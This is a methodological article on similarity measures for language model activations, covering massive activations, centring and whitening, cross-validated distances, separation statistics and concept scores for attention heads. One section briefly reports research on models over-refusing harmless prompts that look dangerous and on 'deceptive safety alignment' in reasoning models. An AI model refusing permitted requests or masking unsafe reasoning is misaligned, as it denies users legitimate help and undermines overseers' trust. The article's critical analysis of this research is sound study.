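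Subtracting the mean doesn't help when a dominant dimension varies across prompts. Suppose a unit has two dimensions and receives the four prompts from the first section, which ask for opposites or plurals in English or French. The first dimension is 1 for opposites and −1 for plurals, and the second is 5 for English and −5 for French. The mean is already 0. The cosine is 0.92 for pairs that share a language, −0.92 for pairs that share a concept, and −1 for pairs that share neither. The concept score is 0, even though the sign of the first dimension identifies the concept.

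Very large values remain common in current models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian et al., 2026) tested 24 checkpoints from eight open model families on the same 5,000 texts. Twenty had massive activations by a common definition, meaning at least one entry was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median entry of the same activation. The largest value in a checkpoint ranged from about 100 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to almost 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. In 22 checkpoints the maximum occurred in the residual stream, so analyses of whole layers are more exposed to this problem than analyses of single heads.

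These values can concentrate most of the variance in a few directions, but models differ enough that each needs its own check. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports peaks around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the layers where models had such large values, one or two principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) explained 50% to 90% of the variance. In Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the maximum was only 30 to 40, and reaching the same share took hundreds of components. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model in which changing the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights during training) prevented the usual outliers.

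Token position also matters. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes massive activations from outlier features, which affect a whole dimension. Massive activations typically occur at a single token position, often the first, and hardly change with the input. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early MLPs produce them, and they persist through the middle layers because later layers only add to the residual stream.

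Recording at the last token usually avoids massive activations, but averaging over all tokens includes them. The largest value that Chen and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B was 17,664, in an activation whose median entry was about 3. If the other tokens are near 0 in that dimension, the average is 589 over a 30-token prompt and 1,178 over a 15-token prompt. All the averaged vectors then point in nearly the same direction, and the Euclidean distances between them mainly reflect differences in prompt length. If the massive activation occurs at the first token, leaving that token out of the average removes this effect.

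### Centring, standardising and whitening

Centring subtracts the mean activation over all stimuli from each activation. It changes cosines but not Euclidean distances. It also removes what the stimuli have in common, which may include part of the concept. If every prompt concerns emotion, the centred activations can still separate joy from anger, but they no longer show what distinguishes emotion from other subjects.

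The mean also depends on how many stimuli each concept contributes. Suppose two concepts have centroids m + c and m − c, and each stimulus adds its own deviation at right angles to everything else. Let c and all the deviations have length 1. If the concepts contribute equally, two stimuli for the same concept have a centred cosine of 0.5. If the first concept contributes 90% of the stimuli, the mean moves towards it, and the cosine falls to 0.04 for pairs of its stimuli but rises to 0.76 for pairs from the smaller concept. The smaller concept then looks far more coherent, although both have the same spread. Giving every concept the same weight in the mean avoids this.

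Standardising goes further and divides each centred dimension by its standard deviation. In the example with four prompts, this raises the concept score from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the corresponding score for language from 0.87 to 0.5. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by how well the cosines between words then matched human judgements of similarity. Standardising worked best and improved the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most cases but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions had exceptionally high variance. They also replaced the entries of each vector with their ranks, which limits the influence of any single entry and improved every layer. (This is separate from ranking the similarities to compute a concept score.)

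Standardising hides how much of a unit's activity each property accounts for. The unit in the example responds five times as strongly to language as to concept, but after standardising the two look equal. A dimension that barely varies gets as much weight as any other, even if its variation is mostly rounding error. The result also depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating all the activations before standardising can change the distances.

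Whitening also removes the correlations between dimensions, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it needs far more data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. When there are no more stimuli than dimensions, as with 1,050 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, whitening linearly independent activations with their own covariance makes every pair equally distant, which removes all information about their geometry. A common safeguard is to shrink the estimated matrix towards a diagonal one, as in *S1 represents multisensory contexts and somatotopic locations*, a study of recorded brain activity. Computing the covariance from deviations around each category's own centroid also helps. Otherwise the difference between the categories counts as variance, and whitening shrinks the contrast the researcher wants to measure.

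Another option is to remove the first few principal components, which can obscure information in the remaining directions. Holmström and colleagues found that two components held 98% of the variance in the layers of Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B where languages overlapped most. At such layers, probes trained on the leading components identified the language no better than chance, but probes trained on the remaining directions were 96% to 99% accurate. Because the average squared Euclidean distance is proportional to the total variance, about 98% of it would come from the two components that don't distinguish the languages. A similarity matrix could therefore make such a layer look invariant to language even though a probe can identify the language almost perfectly.

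In another model, the leading components may contain the concept, so removing them would delete it. The number to remove is also hard to choose. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, RoBERTa's final layer matched human judgements poorly, and removing one gave a better match.

### Why noisy centroids look too far apart

A language model's activations contain no recording noise, but a concept's centroid still depends on which prompts the researcher chose. Another 50 prompts for the same concept would give a slightly different average.

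These random differences always add to a squared distance, because squares can't be negative. If one dimension has a variance of σ² among the stimuli of a category, the average of n stimuli has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. Summing over d dimensions gives

expected squared distance = true squared distance + 2dσ²/n

With 4,096 dimensions, a variance of 1 and 50 stimuli per category, the last term is about 164, so two sets of prompts for the same concept would have an expected squared distance of 164 even though the true distance is 0. With 10 stimuli per category, it would be 819. Mahalanobis distance has the same bias, as *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* points out. Whitening sets every variance to 1, so the bias in the squared distance is again about 164 with 50 stimuli per category.

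If the bias is the same for every pair of categories, it doesn't change how the pairs rank by distance. But a category with fewer or more varied stimuli has a noisier centroid and so appears farther from all the others. Comparing units is also risky, because a layer with larger activations can show larger distances without separating the concepts any better.

A related problem is that noise lowers the cosine between estimated centroids. Suppose a category's true centroid has length 10 after centring, and we estimate it from two separate sets of 50 stimuli. If noise adds about 82 to the squared length of each estimate, in unrelated directions, the cosine between the estimates will be about 100/(100 + 82), or 0.55, instead of 1. Pinier and colleagues avoid this when they compare heads with brain recordings. They scale each output to length 1, average the outputs for each pattern, and take the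 dot product of two averages without rescaling them. This gives the average cosine over all pairs of items, one from each pattern.

Cross-validation removes the bias from squared distances. Let δ be the true difference between two centroids, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in two separate halves of the stimuli. Multiplying the two estimates gives

(δ + e₁) · (δ + e₂) = |δ|² + δ · e₁ + δ · e₂ + e₁ · e₂

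The errors are independent and average 0, so each of the last three terms averages 0. Squaring a single estimate would instead include e₁ · e₁, which is never negative and produces the bias.

Walther and colleagues showed the advantages of this approach for brain imaging in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016), using simulations and four fMRI datasets. Cross-validated distances were unbiased and had a meaningful zero, so one distance could be called twice another. Whitening the noise made every measure they compared more reliable. Continuous distances were also considerably more reliable than classifier accuracy, partly because accuracy depends only on whether each response falls on the correct side of a boundary.

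An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true distance. If the true distance is 0, the dimensions are uncorrelated, and the 50 stimuli per category are split into halves of 25, a single estimate of the squared Euclidean distance would have a standard deviation of about 5. Averaging over many splits reduces this spread. Schütt and colleagues note that about half of the estimates will be negative when the true distance is 0. Replacing the negative values with 0 would make the estimates biased again.

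The researcher also has to choose how to split the stimuli. All rewordings of an item belong in the same half, because otherwise the errors in the two halves are not independent. A split can also test whether a difference is stable. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* compares scans from different sessions, so only differences present in both sessions contribute to the distance. For a language model, one half could contain open-ended prompts and the other multiple-choice prompts. If a unit separates two concepts in both formats but along unrelated directions, the ordinary distance within each format is large, while the cross-validated distance between formats is around 0.

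### Choosing a measure

Three statistics are worth computing before choosing a measure: the average cosine between random pairs, the number of principal components that account for most of the variance, and each dimension's share of the average cosine. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting at least the first two. If centring or standardising changes which units score highest, readers need both sets of results.

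| Question | Measure | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Do activations for the same concept point the same way, however strong they are? | Cosine distance | Centre, giving each category equal weight |
| Do both the direction and the strength of the response depend on the concept? | Euclidean distance | Check whether a few dimensions supply most of the distance |
| Does one neuron respond differently to two stimuli? | Absolute difference | None |
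| Is there a consistent pattern beneath a few dominant dimensions? | Cosine distance | Standardise, leaving out dimensions that barely vary |
| How easily could a linear classifier separate two categories? | Cross-validated Mahalanobis distance | Estimate the covariance within categories and shrink it |
| How far apart are two centroids in the model's own scale? | Cross-validated Euclidean distance | Keep rewordings of an item in the same half |
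| Does the difference stay the same across formats or languages? | Cross-validated Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance | Put a different format or language in each half |

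## Comparing distances within and between categories

If a layer separates requests for opposites from requests for plurals, two requests for opposites should usually be closer together than a request for an opposite and a request for a plural. Checking this requires only the distance between every pair of prompts and a category label for each prompt. Repeating the check at each layer gives a curve that shows where the separation grows and shrinks.

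### Five measures of separation

- The centroid distance is the distance between the average activations of two categories.
- The gap is the mean distance between stimuli from different categories minus the mean distance between different stimuli from the same category.
- The ratio divides the first of these means by the second, so 1 means no separation.
- The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random between-category pair is farther apart than a random within-category pair. Chance is 0.5.
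- R comes from ANOSIM, or analysis of similarities, a test from ecology. It ranks all M distances from smallest to largest and compares the mean rank of the between-category pairs, r_B, with that of the within-category pairs, r_W:

R = (r_B − r_W) / (M/2)

R runs from −1 to 1, and equals 2 × AUC − 1 when there are no ties. To see why, suppose there are b between-category pairs and w within-category pairs, for a total of M = b + w. A pair's rank is 1 plus the number of smaller distances. On average, a between-category distance is larger than w × AUC within-category distances and (b − 1)/2 between-category distances, so the mean between-category rank is r_B = w × AUC + (b + 1)/2. By the same reasoning, the mean within-category rank is r_W = b × (1 − AUC) + (w + 1)/2. The difference r_B − r_W is M × (AUC − ½), and dividing it by M/2 gives R = 2 × AUC − 1.

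The table shows all five measures for the two made-up attention heads from the first section. Head A's similarities depended mostly on the concept and head B's mostly on the language. The distances are cosine distances, and the centroids are averages of activations scaled to length 1.

| Measure | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared centroid distance | 1.375 | 0.375 |
| Mean distance within a concept | 0.25 | 0.75 |
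| Mean distance between concepts | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Gap | 0.56 | −0.19 |
| Ratio | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.5 |
| R | 1 | 0 |

When the design matrix contains only ones and zeros, the concept score is R times a constant that depends on the numbers of pairs (0.83 in this example), so the two rank units in the same order.

The AUC of pairs differs from the AUC that studies usually report for a probe, which is the probability that the probe scores a random stimulus from the target category higher than one from the other category. A probe's AUC can be almost 1 even when the AUC of pairs is barely above 0.5, because a probe can give no weight to every direction in which the categories don't differ.

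### Why the measures disagree

Head B's centroids are some distance apart even though its gap is negative. With only two prompts per concept, the centroids would differ by chance even if the head ignored the concept. The gap corrects for this. For squared Euclidean distances and n stimuli in each category,

gap = squared centroid distance − (V_A + V_B)/n

where V_A and V_B are the variances of the two categories, summed over all dimensions. The subtracted term estimates the bias that cross-validation removes. Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1, so the cosine gap is half the corrected value. For head B the correction is 0.75, which leaves 0.375 − 0.75 = −0.375, or twice the gap in the table. The correction assumes that the stimuli are independent, so it fails if a category contains several rewordings of one item.

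A component that all activations share affects the gap more than the ratio. In the previous section's example, a shared component of length 10 divided every cosine distance by 101. Head A's gap would fall from 0.56 to 0.0056, but its ratio would stay at 3.25. However, the ratio becomes unstable when the distances within categories are close to 0. If all prompts end with the same template, their activations at the last token start out identical, so in the first layers the ratio may be one tiny number divided by another.

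Categories that differ in size and spread can also appear separated when they are not. Suppose one concept has 30 very similar prompts, another has 10 very varied ones, and their centroids coincide. Distances of the same kind differ little in a space with many dimensions, so almost every between-category distance will be larger than the 435 distances within the first concept and smaller than the 45 within the second. The AUC is 435/480, or 0.91, and R is 0.81. With equal numbers of prompts, the AUC would be about 0.5. It is therefore safer to compute the within-category figure for each category separately and average the two.

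Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, divides the centroid distance by the spread within the categories:

S = centroid distance / √[(V_A + V_B)/2]

This makes layers with different spreads easier to compare. In large samples, the ratio of mean squared distances is 1 + S²/2, so S and the ratio carry the same information. Henry computed S at each layer of 35 models for seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and causation. Many of the curves of S across layers had several peaks. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the separation of temporal order peaked at layer 4 and again at layer 12. Reporting only the best layer would hide the earlier peak.

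As Henry points out, S may not track how well a linear classifier could separate the categories, because the denominator of S includes variation in every direction. If prompt length affects the activations more at layer 20 than at layer 10, S will be lower at layer 20 even if a linear classifier could separate the categories equally well at both layers.

### One contrast in twelve languages

The stimuli can be whole languages instead of single prompts. Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, compared languages this way in Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 60 layers. Their corpus has 1,628 sentences in each language, half about African cities, languages, foods and landmarks and half about Western ones. For each language, they subtracted the average activation for sentences about Western topics from the average for sentences about African topics to get a direction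 for the contrast. They then computed the cosine between the directions for each pair of languages.

The nine African languages form 36 pairs with one another and 27 pairs with the three controls, Danish, Finnish and Quechua. The table gives the mean cosines at the 12 layers that Said and Shock sampled, along with the gap and the ratio of cosine distances calculated from them.

| Layer | African pairs | African–control pairs | Gap | Ratio |
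|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.700 | 0.038 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 0.780 | 0.643 | 0.137 | 1.62 |
| 14 | 0.815 | 0.540 | 0.275 | 2.49 |
| 19 | 0.746 | 0.345 | 0.401 | 2.58 |
| 24 | 0.596 | 0.282 | 0.314 | 1.78 |
| 29 | 0.520 | 0.469 | 0.051 | 1.11 |
| 34 | 0.453 | 0.401 | 0.052 | 1.10 |
| 39 | 0.475 | 0.428 | 0.047 | 1.09 |
| 44 | 0.636 | 0.501 | 0.135 | 1.37 |
| 49 | 0.578 | 0.471 | 0.107 | 1.25 |
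| 54 | 0.655 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| 59 | 0.821 | 0.742 | 0.079 | 1.44 |

The choice of measure affects which layers stand out. Layer 24 has a larger gap than layer 14 but a much smaller ratio. Said and Shock used the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic is the AUC multiplied by a constant. Layer 14 has the smallest p-value and therefore the highest AUC, but the gap and the ratio both peak at layer 19.

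The difference was significant at eight of the 12 layers, but not at layers 4, 29, 34 and 39. At layer 4 the directions of all the languages, including those of the controls, were fairly similar. This may be partly because names such as "Bamako" can stay the same in translation.

A large gap can also be non-significant when there are few pairs. The three Afro-Asiatic languages (Hausa, Amharic and Somali) had a mean cosine of 0.760 with one another at layer 19 and 0.369 with the controls, but the adjusted p-value was 0.055. These languages form only three pairs, which the test compares with nine control pairs. The smallest possible one-sided p-value, when all three cosines exceed all nine, is 1/220, and correcting for 12 layers raises it to 0.055, so no result could have passed the 0.05 threshold.

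The reason the African languages group together is less clear. Language family alone doesn't explain it, because at layer 19 the Niger-Congo languages were also much closer to the Afro-Asiatic ones (0.767) than to the controls (0.280). Another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, translated the sentences, and Said and Shock report no independent human check. Differences in translation quality, or in how the tokeniser splits words, could contribute to the gap. The 63 pairs also reuse only 12 directions, so Said and Shock treat their tests as descriptive. In a smaller comparison with another model, Aya Expanse 32B, the African languages stood out from Finnish, the only control, at two of 11 layers.

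### Centroid distances without a measure of spread

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) used centroid distance to study models that detect suicidal thoughts in social media posts. They trained one version of ALBERT, a small language model, on real Reddit posts and another on a mixture of real posts and ChatGPT-written posts about topics the original data covered poorly. For each topic, they computed the cosine distance between the topic's average learned-feature activations and the average for unrelated Reddit posts.

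| Topic | Trained on real posts | Trained on real and synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Racism | 0.024 | 0.239 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The distance was larger in the second model for 11 of the 13 topics. Ghanadian and colleagues conclude that the added posts made the representations of most topics clearer and more distinct.

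However, the topic posts in the test set were synthetic, while the unrelated posts came from real Reddit users. A model that distinguishes ChatGPT's style from human writing would separate every topic from the baseline, and the second model could have learned to do this from the many synthetic posts in its training data. The results could therefore reflect either sensitivity to style or better representations of the topics. Synthetic posts on neutral subjects would have been a better baseline.

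The distances also lack a measure of spread. A distance of 0.2 between averages is a clear separation only if the posts on a topic lie close to their average. Comparing each topic with the other topics, as well as with the baseline, would show whether the model represents racism and immigration differently from each other or only from ordinary posts.

### Harmful and harmless prompts

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) made influential use of the gap in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They studied four chat models that refuse harmful requests, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. They put 100 normal and 100 malicious questions into the same template and recorded each layer's activation at the template's last token. They then drew 500 random normal-normal pairs and 500 random normal-malicious pairs, and compared the average cosine similarity for each type of pair.

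The two averages were almost the same in the first few layers. The difference between them grew in the middle layers and later levelled off. Li and colleagues also plotted the difference in angles, because equal changes in cosine don't correspond to equal changes in angle. A fall in cosine from 1 to 0.98 is a change of 11.5 degrees, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.50 is 1.3 degrees. They used the layers where the difference grew fastest as a first estimate of where the "safety layers" were, then refined the estimate by scaling the weights of different layers.

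Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison in three pre-trained models, the versions before safety training, and found no noticeable gap at any layer. They saw this as consistent with the view that pre-trained models can't distinguish normal from malicious questions, and concluded that safety training creates the safety layers.

The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because leaving out the malicious–malicious pairs can hide a real difference. Suppose the average cosine similarity is 0.25 between two normal questions, 0.25 between a normal and a malicious question, and 0.50 between two malicious questions. The first two figures show no gap. But the average within categories is 0.375, which is 0.125 higher than the average between them, so the centroids must differ.

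Probes provide more direct evidence that pre-trained models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports probe AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944 in three base models without safety training, and 0.946 to 0.976 in the versions with safety training. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts, ignoring their order, reached 0.834 to 0.846. Much of the separation may therefore come from vocabulary, so the probes alone don't establish that base models represent harmfulness itself.

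Vocabulary may also contribute to the gap in chat models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes to separate malicious from ordinary prompts in three chat models. A third group contained harmless prompts that models often refuse because they look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The probes tended to classify these as malicious. The probes may have picked up alarming wording, or the models may mistake these prompts for harmful ones. Including such prompts as a near contrast in a gap analysis would at least show whether the separation follows actual harm.

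Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, applied Li and colleagues' method to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They recorded activations at the marker that opens the reasoning and the marker that opens the answer. In the deeper layers, activations for harmful and harmless prompts were much less similar at the answer marker than at the reasoning marker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training mainly rewards safe answers and leaves the reasoning largely unsupervised.

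The experiment supports a narrower claim about how the model prepares for different kinds of text, not how its representation of a prompt changes as it reasons. To record at the answer marker, Zhou and colleagues inserted it directly after the reasoning marker, so the model wrote no reasoning in between. At the answer marker, the next words are likely to be a refusal for harmful prompts and a reply for harmless ones, and this alone could produce a gap. Zhou and colleagues measured the similarity among harmless prompts only at the reasoning marker. Without the same figure for the answer marker, we can't tell how much of the fall in similarity reflects a general increase in the differences between prompts.

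### When the centroids coincide

Two categories can have the same centroid and still be distinguishable. Suppose a unit has two dimensions. Half the prompts in category A produce the activation (1, 1) and half produce (−1, −1), while half those in category B produce (1, −1) and half produce (−1, 1). Both centroids are (0, 0). All squared distances between the categories are 4. With many prompts at each point, about half the squared distances within a category are 0 and half are 8, so their average is also about 4. The gap is therefore about 0, the ratio about 1 and the AUC about 0.5. The product of the two coordinates still identifies the category every time, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

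The categories differ in their covariance. In A the two numbers always have the same sign, and in B they always have opposite signs. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, used a measure that detects this kind of difference:

F = ‖Σ_A − Σ_B‖ / [½(‖Σ_A‖ + ‖Σ_B‖)]

Here Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the two categories, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. F is 0 when the matrices are identical. In the two-dimensional example, F is √2 (about 1.41), the highest possible value for two covariance matrices with equal norms.

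Ponde and colleagues compared three pairs of categories in BERT-large and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They took 100 sentences per category and averaged the final layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence. Before computing F, they reduced the activations to 50 principal components.

| Categories | Cosine ratio, GPT-OSS-20B | Cosine ratio, BERT-large | F, GPT-OSS-20B | F, BERT-large |
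|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 | 1.238 | 1.267 |
| Information security, theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 | 1.268 | 1.195 |
| Hate speech, other speech | 1.012 | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.492 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that the separation weakens as the distinction becomes less clear to people. The first two rows offer little support for this, because in BERT-large the two related fields had a slightly higher ratio than computer science and Shakespeare. The third row does show a sharp fall, but some of it could come from the similarity of the texts being compared. The hate speech and the other speech both came from tweets about the 2020 US election, so they were similar in topic and style, while definitions of algorithms and lines from Shakespeare differ in almost every way. The labels are also debatable, since the examples of hate speech include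 "Worship of dictator trump", which many readers would call political criticism.

For hate speech, the covariance measure adds only a weak and inconsistent signal. F was larger than expected by chance in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) but not in BERT-large (p = 0.130). When Ponde and colleagues began each sentence with an instruction to classify the text, F fell slightly in both models, to 0.389 and 0.483, and neither value was significant. They infer that the models don't already encode a clear boundary between the two kinds of tweet, but say classification may still be possible.

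A ratio of 1.012 is compatible with either well-separated or heavily overlapping categories, depending on how many dimensions the activations use. If all 2,880 dimensions of GPT-OSS-20B varied equally and independently, the ratio would correspond to centroids 8.3 standard deviations apart. The AUC of pairs would be only 0.63, but the best linear classifier would be right more than 99.99% of the time. If only 50 dimensions varied, the centroids would be 1.1 standard deviations apart and the best linear classifier would be right about 71% of the time. Real activations vary unequally across dimensions, so neither figure is an estimate for these tweets, and a ratio this close to 1 could also be due to chance. Testing a probe on new tweets would help distinguish these possibilities.

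Ponde and colleagues also measured only the final layer, and they note that earlier layers may contain structure that it lacks. The final layer's activations mainly serve to predict the next token in GPT-OSS-20B and tokens hidden from the input in BERT-large. Even identical centroids and covariances at every layer wouldn't prove that a model ignores the distinction, because two distributions can share both and still have different shapes.

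## Scoring each unit against a concept matrix

Searching thousands of attention heads for a concept requires one score per head to rank them by. The stimuli usually cover several concepts in several formats, and comparing two categories at a time ignores much of that structure. A design matrix uses all of it because it contains a prediction for every pair of prompts.

### The procedure

Opiełka and colleagues score each attention head in five steps:

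1. Run all N prompts through the model and record the head's output at the last token of each.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs and put the values in an N-by-N table.
3. Build a design matrix of the same size, with 1 for every pair of prompts that shares a concept and 0 for every other pair, whatever their formats.
4. Take the entries below the diagonal of each table, convert them to ranks, and correlate the two lists. The result is Spearman's ρ, the head's concept score.
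5. Repeat this for every head with the same design matrix, sort the heads by score, and keep the top K.

Step 4 leaves out the diagonal, because every prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the upper half, because it repeats the lower half. Marking the pairs that share a format instead of a concept gives a format score from the same similarities, so checking a nuisance attribute such as format requires no new recordings.

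### Two heads, two concepts and two formats

Suppose two prompts ask for opposites and two ask for plurals, with one of each kind open-ended and the other multiple-choice. The table gives two heads' cosine similarities for the six pairs of prompts, with their ranks from lowest to highest. Head 1 has the same values as head A in the first section, but here the prompts vary in format instead of language.

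| Pair | Shared attribute | Head 1 | Rank | Head 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites open-ended, opposites multiple-choice | Concept | 0.80 | 6 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Plurals open-ended, plurals multiple-choice | Concept | 0.70 | 5 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Opposites open-ended, plurals open-ended | Format | 0.30 | 4 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Opposites multiple-choice, plurals multiple-choice | Format | 0.20 | 3 | 0.85 | 5 |
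| Opposites open-ended, plurals multiple-choice | Neither | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Opposites multiple-choice, plurals open-ended | Neither | 0.15 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 |

When the design matrix contains only ones and zeros and no two similarities are equal, Spearman's correlation simplifies to

score = (r₁ − r₀) × √(p(1 − p)) / s

where r₁ is the mean rank of the pairs marked 1, r₀ is the mean rank of the pairs marked 0, p is the share of pairs marked 1, and s is the standard deviation of all the ranks. Here p is 1/3 and s is 1.71.

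For head 1, the same-concept pairs have a mean rank of 5.5 and the other four pairs have a mean rank of 2.5. The difference of 3 gives a concept score of 0.83. The same-format pairs and the remaining pairs both have a mean rank of 3.5, so the format score is 0. For head 2, the same-concept pairs have a mean rank of 3 and the others have a mean rank of 3.75, which gives a concept score of −0.21. Its format score is 0.83.

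Head 2's score is negative because the same-format pairs take the two highest ranks, and in such a small design none of them also shares a concept. Its same-concept pairs are still slightly more similar than the pairs that share nothing, so the head isn't pushing prompts with the same concept apart. With many prompts per combination of concept and format, some pairs share both, and the effect of format on the score almost disappears.

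### Why a perfect head doesn't score 1

Head 1's 0.83 is the highest possible score here. The design matrix has only two distinct values, while the head's similarities take six, so their ranks can't match exactly.

The same formula gives the highest possible score for a large set of prompts. If there are M pairs without ties, the ranks run from 1 to M and their standard deviation is √((M² − 1)/12), or about M/√12 for large M. R, the measure of separation from the previous section, is the difference between the two mean ranks divided by M/2. Substituting R × M/2 for r₁ − r₀ gives

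score = (R × M/2) × √(p(1 − p)) × √12 / M = R × √(3p(1 − p))

A head that separates the concepts perfectly has an R of 1, so its score is √(3p(1 − p)). This maximum is 0.87 for two equally common concepts, where p is about 1/2, and 0.60 for seven, where p is about 1/7. The table applies the formula to several designs that researchers have used.

| Design | Attribute | Pairs that share it | Highest score |
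|---|---|---|---|
| Opiełka and colleagues | Concept (seven) | 14.2% | 0.60 |
| Opiełka and colleagues | Open-ended or multiple-choice | 55.5% | 0.86 |
| Pinier and colleagues | Abstract pattern (eight) | 12.4% | 0.57 |
| Li and Webb | Role | 48.7% | 0.87 |
| Li and Webb | Token | 2.6% | 0.27 |

The maximum is the same for every head on a given attribute, so it doesn't affect how heads rank on that attribute, but it does affect comparisons between attributes. In Opiełka and colleagues' design, a head that scores 0.5 for both concept and question type separates the concepts much better than the question types, with an R of 0.83 against 0.58. In Li and Webb's design, a head that perfectly encoded the token would score only 0.27, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it hardly encodes the token. Dividing each score by its maximum, or reporting R, avoids this mistake.

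### How Opiełka and colleagues selected their heads

Opiełka and colleagues used seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English. Fifty prompts for each of the 21 combinations gave 1,050 in total. They scored every attention head in two Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7B and 72B), then added the outputs of the top-scoring heads to form a concept vector for each prompt.

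The score gives a ranking but no cut-off, so K has to be chosen another way. Opiełka and colleagues tried values from 1 to 50 and kept those that worked best for steering with the vectors. The best value was 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, 3 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 5 in the two larger models. Pinier and colleagues also treat the score as a continuous ranking rather than a way to define a type of head. For one analysis of Llama 3.1 70B, they took the 150 highest-scoring heads, which lay in layers 22 to 39 of 80.

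Most of the heads with the highest concept scores are not among the causally important heads that make up function vectors. The top five heads by each criterion did not overlap in any of the four models, although both kinds of head occur in similar layers. The top 100 lists shared 28 heads in Llama 3.1 8B (about 10 expected by chance), 6 in Llama 3.1 70B (about 2), 39 in Qwen 2.5 7B (about 13) and 13 in Qwen 2.5 72B (about 2). This overlap is small but about three to seven times what chance would produce, so the two properties are somewhat related.

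### What the selected heads encode

In Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors cluster by concept across formats, unlike function vectors. The average cosine similarity within a question type (open-ended or multiple-choice) was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues interpret the 0.55 as a sign that concept vectors keep some information about format. We can't tell how much from this figure alone, because a component shared by all the vectors would also raise it. The average similarity between question types would provide a baseline.

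Multiple-choice prompts ask for a letter and open-ended prompts ask for a word, so the function vectors might have clustered by type of answer rather than by format. Opiełka and colleagues checked this by adding multiple-choice prompts that asked for the word itself, and the function vectors still clustered by format.

Their earlier preprint, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, built concept vectors from the top three heads. Vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors also clustered by concept when the model gave a wrong answer, so the heads can identify the relation even if the model fails to apply it. The vectors clustered mainly by surface features when the prompt contained one solved example, and increasingly by concept when it contained two or more.

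The preprint used a separate design matrix for each attribute. The heads that scored highest for question type, and for whether the answer appears in the prompt, were in early layers. Those that scored highest for verbal concepts were in early to middle layers, and those that scored highest for the answer's language and type were in late layers. The heads in function vectors encoded all of these attributes to some extent.

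A head can also get a high concept score by responding to vocabulary, which differs between relations. Tense prompts consist of verbs, plural prompts consist of nouns, and translation prompts contain two languages. In the multiple-choice format, the wrong options came from other answers for the same relation, so the options also give information about the concept. A head that responds to word class would group some of these prompts correctly in every format. A separate score for antonym and synonym prompts, which can use the same words, would show whether a head distinguishes the relations themselves.

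A head can also have a positive concept score without being invariant to format. Suppose a head produces similar outputs only when two prompts share both concept and format, and all other pairs have equally low similarities apart from small random differences. In the 1,050-prompt design, about a third of same-concept pairs also share a format, so the head's R would be 0.33 and its concept score 0.20, a third of the maximum, even though it doesn't represent the concept across formats. Pinier and colleagues point out that including several formats broadens the criterion but doesn't prove invariance. Computing the score only over pairs from different formats would test invariance directly, and this head would score about 0.

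Pinier and colleagues use another cross-format measure. For each head, they compute one RDM from multiple-choice items and another from open-ended items, then correlate the two. The average correlation was 0.40 across 73 high-scoring heads in Llama 3.1 70B. A high value means the patterns have similar relations to one another in both formats. But RDMs don't show whether the patterns have been rotated, so a head could score high even if it uses unrelated directions for the two formats.

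### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 preprint also searched for heads that encode "previous" and "next". Each concept had three kinds of task. In one, the model had to name the neighbour of an item in a familiar list, such as the day after Monday. In the other two, the model was given a row of letters or words mixed with dots and an asterisk, and had to copy the item before or after the asterisk.

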